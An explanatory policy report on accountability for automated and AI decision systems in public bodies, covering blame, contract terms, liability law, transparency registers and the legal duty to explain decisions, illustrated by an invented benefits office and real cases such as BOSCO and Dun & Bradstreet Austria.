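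Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, thinks that blaming the person at the top or the whole organisation, as people often do, ends the search for those responsible too early. A leader who publicly "takes responsibility" usually suffers few consequences, and if only the organisation is at fault, its careful and careless members share the blame equally. Thompson suggests describing the failure more narrowly. Perhaps nobody at the benefits office caused 1,960 wrongful stoppages alone, but one manager may have set the ten-minute limit without timing any reviews, and another may have installed an update without testing it.

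Thompson criticises the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately blaming no individuals and listing general faults instead, such as a "failure of imagination". Officials who wanted to prevent another attack could not tell from such findings whose job needed to change.

Blame can also settle on one person who does not deserve most of it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents involving automated systems and found that blame tended to fall on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Newspapers blamed the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 on operator error. The operators had made errors, but the control room had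 no direct display of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with a filter.

Elish found a similar pattern after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking did not work while Uber's system was driving.

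Elish's evidence comes from a few accidents and how the press and official reports described them. It concerns perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and cannot show how common the pattern is in public offices. One of her own cases, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, does not fit the pattern. The machine gave patients massive overdoses, but the public learned of this only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Wrongful benefit refusals also come to light slowly, so investigators may have time to look beyond the caseworker. After Robodebt, some of the blame did reach senior officials.

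But the caseworker is often the only person a claimant speaks to. A participant in *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the UK public sector, described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a care assessment and noticed that the summary was badly wrong. If she had missed this, her client might have received the wrong care plan. She would have been the obvious person to blame, and perhaps nobody would have asked who gave her the tool or how they had tested it.

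### Naming three officials

Thompson proposes naming overseers in advance, who must each monitor the organisation and, when necessary, change it or recommend changes. He admits the irony of adding more people to solve the problem of many hands, but the overseers have precisely defined responsibilities. For an AI system, one official could answer for its goals, another for how it runs and a third for complaints. The benefits office might record these roles as follows.

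| Official | Answers for | Can do without further approval |
|---|---|---|
| Head of policy | The target, the threshold and what happens after a flag | Change the threshold; end automatic stops; reject an update |
| Head of operations | Tests, logs, and reviewers' time and training | Switch the system off; return to the previous version; give reviewers longer |
| Head of complaints | Correcting individual cases and spotting patterns in them | Restore a payment the same day; order a fresh look at similar cases |

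The last column is the most important. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that the people a bureaucracy makes responsible need both room for discretion and something to lose. Workers in a moral crumple zone have something to lose but no discretion. Australia's aged-care delegates are close to this position because they formally make a decision they cannot change. An outsider can test the arrangement by asking each official when they last used one of their powers.

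The update that raised the false-positive rate for disabled claimants is an example of how the roles work together. Disabled people made up 50% of the rightful claimants whom the system flagged before the update, and 60% afterwards. Suppose the head of complaints upholds 40 complaints in the months after the update, 24 of them from disabled claimants. If everyone is equally likely to complain, she would have expected about 20 under the old version. But even under that version, a count of 24 or more would occur by chance about one time in seven, so she cannot be sure that anything has changed.

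She can tell the head of operations, though, who can test the two versions against each other. The head of policy then decides whether to reject the update. If one of them does nothing, a parliamentary committee will know whom to question and what to ask.

A small council may have to give two of these jobs to one person. It should keep complaint handling separate if it can, because an official who chose the threshold has a reason to treat every complaint as an isolated case. For AI agents, DeBardeleben similarly recommends that the process proposing an action should not be that action's only approver and auditor. The record should also show who held each post and when, since a court or inquiry may not examine a decision until years later.

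### Contract terms that keep answers available

These officials will struggle to answer questions if only the supplier has the information. According to Sanchez-Graells, the UN Working Group recommends clear documentation of a system's capabilities, its limitations and the origins of its data. The office has the most leverage before it signs the contract, so by then it should settle the terms for logs and tests, updates, audit, litigation, trade secrets and exit.

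For every case, the office needs to log the input data, the score, the threshold, the model version and what the reviewer did. It should keep its own copy of the log for longer than any claimant has to appeal or sue. If the supplier deletes its logs after six months and an appeal takes eight, nobody can tell the tribunal what the score was. With good logs, investigators can trace even an agent's behaviour. DeBardeleben notes that Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions from the July break-in. The office should also receive the supplier's test results, including the bad ones, and have the right to run its own tests.

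The supplier should give perhaps 30 days' notice before it changes the model or its instructions, and less for urgent security fixes. It should keep the old version available so that the head of operations can switch back to it. The right to audit should extend to subcontractors, because the supplier may rent its underlying model from a larger company that has no contract with the office.

If a claimant goes to court, the office will need the supplier to preserve evidence and provide a witness who can explain the system, at a price agreed in advance. Suppliers have a legitimate interest in hiding their code from competitors. The contract can protect that interest and still state that confidentiality never prevents disclosure to a court, an auditor or an ombudsman, and never covers the facts that counted against a claimant in her own case. A judge can limit who sees the code itself. The Dutch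 state lost the SyRI case partly because the judges could not check the model, and an office that had promised its supplier complete secrecy could lose for the same reason.

The contract should also let the office leave the supplier. The office needs its records in a format that other software can read, and the supplier's help during the handover. If it can't realistically leave, it will struggle to enforce the other terms, because the supplier knows the office has to stay. Caputo suggests that governments may need to develop their own AI for core functions, since vendors may put revenue ahead of the public good. Few local councils could afford this, but several might share a system.

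The contract also determines who pays when things go wrong. SCL reports that the UK taskforce expects contracts to remain the main way of dividing AI risk between companies and their customers. Suppose the office pays £200,000 a year for its system, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fee. If the office has to compensate 980 households at £500 each, taxpayers bear at least £290,000 of the £490,000 total. The office must also pay the arrears, but it would have owed that money anyway.

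### When a claimant can sue the supplier

A claimant has no contract with the supplier, so she needs another legal basis to sue it. In the United States, she can sue a private company for violating her constitutional rights if it acted "under color of" state law, for example by running part of a government programme jointly with officials. People wrongly accused of fraud through Michigan's automated unemployment system, MiDAS, sued state officials and companies that had worked on the system. A supplier that helps to process cases every day is probably more exposed to such claims than one that only delivers the software.

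Discrimination law may offer another route. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant proceed with claims against Workday, whose software screens applications, on the theory that the company had acted as an agent of the employers using its software. The ruling depended on employment statutes, so it does not automatically extend to decisions about benefits.

American suppliers may also have a defence if the government told them what to build. In *Boyle v United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected federal contractors from some claims over defective designs. The defence applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The case concerned a military helicopter, and courts disagree about how far the defence extends. If it applied to software,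 a public body that specified the target and threshold in detail would make its supplier harder to sue.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. That is also the deadline for member states to implement it, as Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime* notes. The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. Software, including AI, counts as a product. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. Developers remain liable for defects they introduce through updates.

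The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own. When a benefits office wrongly stops someone's payments, their main loss is financial, so the directive will not usually help them. They might have a claim if the stoppage made them ill, but they would have to show that the software was defective and had caused the illness.

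The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have been more useful to her. It covered fault-based claims and left national law to decide which losses counted. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claimants whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive therefore depend mainly on national rules, which vary.

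In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 also makes producers liable without proof of fault, but the taskforce concluded that the Act generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. A claimant harmed by standalone software would usually have to prove negligence. According to SCL, the taskforce thinks that developers of narrow, task-specific tools may often owe a duty of care, while developers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable when someone else uses a model in an unforeseeable or badly tested way. The supplier of a benefits-scoring model would therefore face a greater risk of liability than the developer of a language model that the benefits office adapted itself. But English courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, which would again defeat many benefits claims.

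The act is "no longer fit for purpose", according to the Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025). The Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on provisional proposals, set out on its *Product liability* page, to bring standalone software and AI within the act and let courts presume a defect when proof is exceptionally difficult. The proposals would also provide for compensation for psychiatric harm and for the destruction or corruption of data. The main proposals do not mention purely financial loss.

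The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to change the law. Even after that reform, a British claimant who had lost only her benefit would probably do better to pursue the office, which could recover from its supplier whatever their contract allowed.

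## Telling the public which systems are in use

Before a claimant can sue anyone over an AI system, she has to know it exists. The benefits office's letter mentioned only "a check of your circumstances". She could look for the system in a public register, if the government requires public bodies to keep one. She could also make a freedom-of-information request, which obliges a public body to release documents unless an exemption applies. Journalists, auditors and lawyers use registers and information requests, but most claimants will not.

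### What a useful entry contains

*AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool* (Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini) presents a template for register entries that campaigners and academics in a UNESCO network had developed by April 2026. The group first compared 27 existing initiatives. Most gave each system's name and the agency using it, but few gave error rates for different groups of people or ways to complain, which are the details a wrongly refused claimant needs most. The comparison is rough, because some of the 27 are research projects not designed as registers, and the group examined only Canada's database closely.

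The template has 50 questions, 32 of which the group considers essential. That is a lot for a small office to answer, but two of the template's ideas take almost no effort to adopt. The entry's title describes the service, such as "automated welfare eligibility scoring", instead of naming the product, and the last field lists what information remains unavailable.

The benefits office could publish the following entry. It assumes that the office uses the higher threshold, that an official now reviews every flag, and that the supplier has recently retrained the model.

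| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Risk scoring of benefit renewals |
| Purpose | To choose which of 100,000 renewals a year an official should check |
| Legal basis | The section of the benefits statute that lets the office stop paying people who are no longer entitled. A high score is not a ground for stopping a payment |
| Role in the decision | The system flags files. An official reviews each one before any payment stops, and can clear it |
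| Data | Income, tax and address records, and the history of earlier claims |
| Results | Flags about 1,000 of 2,000 wrong claims, and 980 of 98,000 rightful ones |
| Error rates by group | Wrongly flags 3% of disabled claimants and 0.5% of others. No reliable figures by ethnicity |
| Quality of review | In the latest test, officials failed to clear 40% of false flags |
| Supplier | The company's name, the annual price (£200,000) and the date the contract ends |
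| Last change | July: the supplier retrained the model. The rate for disabled claimants had been 2.5% |
| Complaints | Telephone number of the head of complaints, who can restore a payment the same day, and how to appeal to the tribunal |
| Not published | The exact threshold and the weight of each fact, to prevent evasion. Courts and auditors can see both |

An office would probably be most tempted to leave out the test of how well its reviewers catch false flags. If officials miss 40% of the 980 false flags, about 390 rightful claimants a year lose their payments. An entry that gave an overall false-positive rate of 1% and promised "human review" would be accurate, but readers could not work out from it how many rightful claimants lose their payments, or that disabled claimants are six times as likely as others to be wrongly flagged.

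The office should print the entry's web address on every decision letter, since few claimants will look for a register. A claimant can learn from the entry that a system flagged her file and how often the system is wrong, but not why the office refused her claim. Explaining the refusal is a separate duty.

### How the registers compare

No two of the main registers cover the same things.

| Register | Who has to publish | What they list | What it leaves out |
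|---|---|---|---|
| UK algorithmic transparency records | Central government departments, and national bodies that deal with the public | Tools that significantly influence decisions about people or interact with them directly | Councils and police forces, unless they volunteer |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | No general legal duty, but ministries promised to list high-risk systems by the end of 2025 | Algorithms that affect people, including simple ones | Whatever public bodies choose not to submit |
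| US federal inventory | Most federal agencies, every year | Nearly all uses of AI, including internal ones | The Defense Department, intelligence agencies, and automation that is not AI |
| EU database (planned) | Suppliers of high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them | The system's purpose and status, and a summary of the public body's impact assessment | Public access to entries on policing, migration and border control |

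In the UK, the duty to publish a record of a tool depends on how a department uses it. The Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) gives the example of software that turns handwriting into text. A department that uses it to archive old papers need not publish a record, but one that uses it to read application forms must, because applicants may fare worse if the software misreads their handwriting.

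Ministers made the records mandatory in February 2024, but departments were slow to produce them. According to *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the official Data in government blog, the register held 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old, so it had held about six in May 2024, more than two years after the standard first appeared. In *United Kingdom digital governance story*, Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official who had to get departments to comply, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting does not mean teams will submit their records immediately.

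The register held 125 records by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. The government had met its target of publishing a record by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March of that year. But the target did not cover public bodies attached to the departments, or tools that a department had failed to identify. An outsider cannot tell from the register how many of those there are.

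Comparing the official register with an independent one can reveal gaps. Public Law Project, a British legal charity, runs a register called Tracking Automated Government, which had recorded 55 tools used in administrative decisions as of 2025. The government's total of 59 is close, but its register includes chatbots that only answer questions, so finding gaps would require matching the tools by name. A tool that appears only on the charity's list might belong to a council, be out of use, or be one that a department should have recorded.

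Public Law Project is studying what information people need to challenge an automated decision in court, and when they need it. A claimant in England and Wales usually has at most three months to apply for judicial review, so if a department publishes its record of a tool a year after introducing it, the first people affected may have missed the deadline.

The US inventory is about 29 times as long as the British one, but this is weak evidence that the US government uses more AI, because the American list includes internal tools that British departments don't have to record. Caputo cites 3,611 uses from the version updated in April 2026, of which agencies classed 445, or about 12%, as high-impact. An AI use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, or if it could affect people's safety. The high-impact uses make a better comparison,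 though agencies decide for themselves which uses qualify. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 20 agencies' inventories from an earlier round and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15.

In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that central government bodies had told it about 433 AI systems, of which only 5% were in the public register. Many of the 433 were experiments or internal tools, and no law required the bodies to register them, so leaving them out did not break the law. The omissions still show how little the public could learn from a voluntary register.

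The EU database will have a firmer legal basis, but public bodies will not have to add entries until the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems begin. A benefits office using such a system will then have to register itself and its use of the system, and summarise its impact assessment. The Act does not require the entry to include error rates by group, so a claimant might learn that the office had considered the risk to disabled people, but not that the system wrongly flags, say, 3% of them.

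### What Australian agencies publish

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) oversees both freedom-of-information and privacy law. In October 2025 its staff searched the websites of 23 federal agencies, all of which have statutory authority to automate decisions. They wanted to know whether a member of the public could find out, with fairly simple searches, if an agency was doing so. The results are in OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*:

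- Four agencies (17%) disclosed that they used automated decision-making.
- Nine (39%) referred to it without confirming that they used it.
- Ten (43%) did not mention it.

None of the 23 agencies had published a policy on automated decisions, although Australian law requires agencies to publish the rules and practices they use to make decisions that affect the public.

Some of the 83% of agencies that disclosed nothing may have had nothing to disclose, since an agency can have the power to automate decisions and never use it. The OAIC did not ask the agencies what they did, but searched for outside evidence such as news articles. It reports in its text that two of the agencies that had disclosed nothing were probably using automation, but lists three in its agency-by-agency results. If three is correct, seven agencies used or probably used automated decisions, and four of them disclosed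 it. The true proportion may be lower, because journalists may also have missed some agencies that used automation without disclosing it.

One agency stated prominently that it did not use AI in its decisions without human oversight. Reviewers then found that its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may well have been true, because fee calculations rarely need AI, but it would have given readers the wrong impression. The OAIC therefore recommends that agencies disclose every type of automation, from simple calculators to machine learning.

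The four agencies that disclosed their use of automation included the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, which runs the aged-care assessments. The OAIC credited the department with publishing a web page that gave basic information and brief examples. Such a page can be accurate but still not tell an older person that her assessor cannot override the algorithm. The OAIC found that none of the four agencies clearly explained how it used automation in practice.

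The OAIC accepts some of the blame because its guidelines had not told agencies that they had to publish information about automated decision-making. It is changing them. The existing law also gives agencies a reason to publish more. Under section 10 of the Freedom of Information Act, an agency must not let a person suffer because of an unpublished rule if she could lawfully have avoided the harm had she known the rule. Suppose an Australian benefits office treated a late medical certificate as a sign of risk and never said so. A claimant who would have sent hers on time had she known could argue that the office may not hold the delay against her.

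A separate duty to publish does not seem to have produced much useful information so far. Australian agencies have had to post statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, many of the statements were hard to find or not very informative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

### The duty that begins on 10 December 2026

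From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require agencies and many companies to disclose automated decisions in their privacy policies. According to the law firm MinterEllison (2026), this requirement has three conditions. The organisation must have arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it. The decision must be one that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The program must also use personal information about that person.

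The policy then has to state what kinds of personal information the program uses, which kinds of decision it makes alone, and which it contributes to. The duty covers decisions that benefit people as well as refusals, and it applies to systems that organisations set up before the law changed.

"Computer program" has a wide meaning here. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, the OAIC's September guidance treats a spreadsheet with automated formulas as a computer program. An organisation cannot avoid the duty just by having a person make the final decision. It has to consider how much that person relies on the program and whether they can override it. On that approach, the aged-care department would almost certainly have to disclose its classification algorithm. It would also have to choose whether to list the classification as a decision that the program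 makes alone, which would be awkward because the department says its delegates make the decision.

If the invented benefits office were in Australia, its policy would show whether payments can stop without an official's involvement, which would be a real improvement on the refusal letter. But the office could comply with a policy of a few paragraphs that leaves out most of the sample entry above. The policy would not have to include error rates, the supplier's name or the date of the last update. The new law also does not give claimants a general right to human review.

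### BOSCO and the right to see source code

Sometimes the public can get the details only by asking for them, and a refusal can take years to overturn. Spain gives some households a discount on their electricity bills, and government software called BOSCO checks whether applicants qualify. Civio, a non-profit newsroom that had built an online guide to the discount, heard from people who seemed to have been wrongly denied it. In 2018, Civio asked the responsible ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code.

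The ministry did not provide them, so Civio complained to Spain's transparency council. In 2019 the council ordered the ministry to release the specification and test results, but let it withhold the code as intellectual property. Civio concluded from the documents it obtained that BOSCO was refusing the discount to some people who were entitled to it, including some pensioners.

Civio went to court to get the source code and lost twice, in 2021 and 2024. The courts accepted that the code was intellectual property and that publishing it could help attackers find weaknesses in a system that handled personal data. On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned those rulings and recognised Civio's right to the code. It held that intellectual property does not automatically justify refusing a request for information, and that a court must weigh it against the public interest in access. That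 interest was strong because the program determined whether people received a social benefit. The judges also reasoned that publication can improve security, because it gives the authorities a reason to build the program carefully and lets outsiders find flaws that officials have missed.

Courts in Spain still have to weigh each case, so the ruling does not give everyone a right to the code of every public system. BOSCO was the government's own program, and a company that had built a system with its own money might have a stronger claim to secrecy. The ruling also took seven years. In the meantime, the specification and test results helped Civio identify wrongful refusals, so someone requesting information may do better to ask for those documents first.

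### What source code leaves out

BOSCO applies rules that people wrote, so anyone who can read its code can find out what they are. The code of a trained model may reveal very little. It could consist of a few lines that multiply each fact about a claimant by a number, add up the results, and flag the claim if the total exceeds a threshold. The numbers, called weights, come from training, and the supplier may store them in a separate file.

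Suppose the benefits office's system flags claimants who score above 2.5. In January, the model gives irregular income a weight of 2 and a late medical certificate a weight of 0. A claimant with both gets a score of 2, so the system does not flag her. In July, the supplier retrains the model, and the late certificate now has a weight of 1. Her score is now 3 and the system flags her, although nobody has changed the code.

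If the weights are available and the model is simple, outsiders can calculate scores themselves. La Quadrature du Net did this for the French family benefits score, using the weights in older versions it had obtained. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them how it will treat a claimant. People would learn more by running the model on test cases.

A system's code and weights don't show how often it is wrong, what data the supplier trained it on, or whether officials check its output. Anyone requesting information about a trained model should therefore also ask for the decision threshold, the version in use on a particular date, test results by group, and the instructions to staff. If the system is built on a language model, the request should also include the written instructions the office gives the model.

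### Objections to publication

People may use what they learn about a system to game it. The Dutch government gave this reason for hiding SyRI's risk model, and the UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* accepts gaming as a ground for withholding information. If dishonest claimants learned that a shared address raised their scores, some would give a different one. But knowing the system's purpose, its legal basis or its error rate for disabled people would not help them cheat. Some changes in behaviour would be welcome, such as reporting income on time.

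The office can also test whether people are gaming the system. At the higher threshold, about 1% of unflagged files are wrong. If officials checked 2,000 of these files at random, they would expect to find about 20 wrong ones. Finding 40 the year after publication would suggest that people had learned to avoid a flag, although a change in the economy could also cause the increase.

British departments that worry about people gaming a system usually still have to publish a record of it, but with less detail. For example, the UK Government tells them to describe the type of data broadly. It also recommends that they give a reason when they leave a field blank. They may omit the whole record only in rare cases, such as when the tool's existence must stay secret. This seems a sensible compromise for a public register, provided that a court or auditor can still see the full version.

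Security is a stronger objection to publishing code than to publishing a register entry, which contains nothing an attacker could run. The Spanish court's reply depends on someone fixing the flaws that outsiders report, and a small office may not have anyone who can. It could pay for an independent security test, fix any flaws the testers find, and remove passwords and server details before releasing the code. If the risk is still too high, an outside expert could inspect the code in confidence.

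Suppliers may object that publication would reveal their trade secrets. That objection is fair for weights and training methods, which a competitor could copy, but much weaker for the false-positive rate, which measures how the office treats its claimants. Under British policy, companies selling to government should accept this level of openness, and public bodies should say so when they invite bids.

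The last objection is that entries take too much staff time. Suppose an entry takes 40 hours to write. The benefits office has one system, so it would spend about an eighth of the 330 hours its officials would need to review 1,980 flags at ten minutes each. A department with 100 tools would need 4,000 hours, or two to three full-time staff for a year. Much of the information should already be in impact assessments and test results. If it isn't, most of the hours would go to tests that the department should have run anyway.

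It is harder to say how much the public gains in return. In *Working in the open*, the UK's Government Digital Service reports that in March 2026 it evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust, but it gives no result. Trust may be the wrong measure anyway, because someone who learned from the benefits office's entry that about 390 rightful claimants a year lose their payments would have good reason to trust the system less.

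## Giving an applicant the reasons for a decision

Each year the benefits office's system flags 980 claimants who are entitled to their payments, and about 390 of them lose the money because reviewers fail to clear them. If the reviewers also mistakenly clear one in ten of the 1,000 wrong claims, they stop the other 900, and about 30% of the letters announcing a stopped payment go to people who are entitled to the money. A claimant who receives such a letter needs the reasons for the decision in her case to judge whether she is one of them.

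### What reasons are for

Reasons help a claimant decide whether to appeal. If the office tells her that her income was too high and gives the figure, she can compare it with her payslips. If her income was in fact too high, she can avoid a hopeless appeal.

Reasons also help correct errors without a judge. The claimant often knows something the office does not, for example, that a payment was a loan or that a record belongs to her sister. She can only point this out if she knows which payment or record counted against her.

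Having to give reasons also makes officials check their own decisions. An official who must write down which facts satisfy which legal rule may notice that none do. An office that stopped payments overnight on the score alone would have no legal ground to write down. The requirement is less effective when staff can insert a standard paragraph without thinking about the case.

Finally, a public body shows a claimant respect by giving her reasons. It treats her as someone who can follow an argument about her own life and answer it, which matters even when the decision is correct and she would never appeal. Accurate statistics that she cannot understand do little to show this respect.

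An explanation of the software alone serves none of these purposes. "Your score was high because you changed address twice" may explain why the system flagged a file, but it does not justify stopping payments. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) makes a related argument about credit scoring. It finds that methods for generating explanations are inadequate and calls for "justifiable AI", with a broad reading of what the law means by an explanation.

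### Where the duty comes from

Several duties can apply to the same letter, and each has its own trigger.

| Source | When it applies | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| General administrative law | Varies by country and statute, usually with or without software | The facts and legal grounds for the decision |
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | When a body obtains data for solely automated decisions with significant effects | General information about the logic and likely consequences |
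| GDPR, Article 15 | On request, for the same kind of decision | An explanation of how the system used her data |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | On request, when a significant decision is based on the output of a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, and ways to contest it |
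| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal systems that make administrative decisions or help to make them | A meaningful explanation of how and why the decision was made |
| US constitutional due process | When government takes away a protected interest, such as a benefit someone already receives | Notice of the reasons and a chance to respond |

Administrative law is the best place for an office to start, because its duties usually apply even when an official makes the decision. Section 39 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires a written decision to include its main factual and legal grounds. It exempts decisions produced with automatic equipment if the circumstances do not call for reasons. The exemption is sensible for a printed fee notice, but an office would struggle to justify relying on it when stopping someone's benefit.

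English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but judges often require them when fairness demands it. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to tell prisoners serving life sentences why he had set their minimum terms, partly because they could not otherwise detect an unlawful decision. Statutes require reasons in some other cases. A Universal Credit claimant whose decision notice contains no reasons has a month to ask for a written statement of them.

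French law is unusually specific about what a public body must explain when it bases an individual decision on an algorithm. The person affected can ask how much the algorithm contributed and in what way, which data it processed and where they came from, which parameters and weightings it applied to her case, and what operations it carried out. At its higher impact levels, Canada's directive requires explanations of refusals to include similar details, the main factors that justified the decision, and the options for challenging it.

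The GDPR's explanation duties apply only to solely automated decisions, so an office can fall outside them by having an official properly review each flag. It would still have to give whatever reasons administrative law requires. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* points out that the Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty, Convention 108, has more generous wording.

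Timing is another weakness of the GDPR. The information under Articles 13 and 14 is general and comes before any decision. An applicant can get an explanation of the decision about her under Article 15, but she has to ask for it, and the public body normally has a month to reply. If she also has a month to appeal, the deadline may pass before she knows whether she has a case.

The UK's Article 22C, which took effect in February 2026, requires a body to give people information about significant decisions it has automated, let them comment, provide human intervention if they ask, and let them contest the result. The article does not list what the information must contain, so it leaves an office more room to write a vague letter than the French rules do.

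In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v Kelly* (1970) that a state had to give welfare recipients notice of its reasons, and a hearing, before it stopped their payments. *Mathews v Eldridge* (1976) allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing later. Under *Mathews*, courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. The Supreme Court has not settled whether people applying for the first time have the same protection as those already receiving a benefit.

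### Whether Article 86 already applies

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the body that used the AI system. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could cover decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, an opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) say the right covers systems that authorities use to assess, grant, restrict, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. They argue that a decision can be "based on" a system's output even if an official examined the case, as long as output of that kind could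 substantially influence the result. The act's recital is a little stricter, since it refers to decisions based mainly on the output.

The date from which a claimant can use the right is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives it as 2 August 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the right's practical reach depends on the timetable for high-risk systems, which now begins on 2 December 2027.

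The argument for the earlier date is that the European Union postponed only the first three sections of the act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the postponing regulation did not amend it or change its date, so it began to apply in August 2026 along with most of the act. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", a list that is already public.

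Even if a court accepted that reply, the act's grace period for existing systems would cover any system that stops a benefits claimant's payment before December 2027. Article 86 therefore seems to have formally applied since August 2026 without giving her anything she could enforce before 2 December 2027. If the system's design does not change, she might have to wait until August 2030.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a claimant subject to a fully automated decision would still rely mainly on the GDPR. EU or national law can also create exceptions to Article 86, which matters for fraud checks.

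### What the EU's court requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what a person can demand under Article 15 of the GDPR. A mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to tell her about the logic involved, and the company went to court, claiming a trade secret.

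In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the company had breached the GDPR. The company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did not help her understand how it had arrived at her score. The ruling was final, but Vienna's city authorities, responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already told her enough. CK then sued the city.

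The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the data about her, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation. She had reason to be suspicious, because the information the company had sent her showed a very good credit rating, while the rating it had used was bad enough to lose her the contract.

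On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company could not meet that duty by sending her a complex formula or by describing every step of the process, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It also could not refuse on the ground that the process was too complicated to explain. She had to be able to understand which of her personal data the system had used. The CJEU suggested that, for a credit score, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The company also had to explain the difference between the good rating it had disclosed and the bad one it had used.

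The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. It was more concerned with whether CK could contest the decision than with whether she could recalculate her score. Most claimants would probably find it more useful to know what would have changed the decision than to see a formula. Someone trying to prove that a company has given a false explanation would still need more information.

Under the same ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in that case. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this. The company could therefore no longer decide alone to withhold the formula from CK, although the authority or court might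 still allow it to.

Article 15 applies to public bodies as well as companies, so a benefits office that automated its decisions would have the same duty. The office would be unwise to wait for applicants to request its reasons, since a dispute over them can take years. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling and the CJEU's, and few people could live without a benefit for that long.

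### Care hours in Idaho and Arkansas

American courts have dealt with the same problem in programmes closer to the invented office. Idaho used a formula to set yearly budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Around 2011, many budgets fell. The state's notices gave the new amount but did not explain the drop, and when lawyers asked for the formula, officials called it a trade secret.

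In *K.W. v Armstrong*, a class action on behalf of about 4,000 people, a federal appeals court in 2015 upheld an order that stopped the state from cutting budgets without adequate notice. Once the plaintiffs' lawyers could examine the formula, they found that the state had collected records to build it but discarded most of them as incomplete or unreliable. In 2016 the trial judge held that the formula was so unreliable that using it to set budgets violated due process. A better notice letter would not have fixed the formula, but nobody could have proved the formula unreliable while it was secret.

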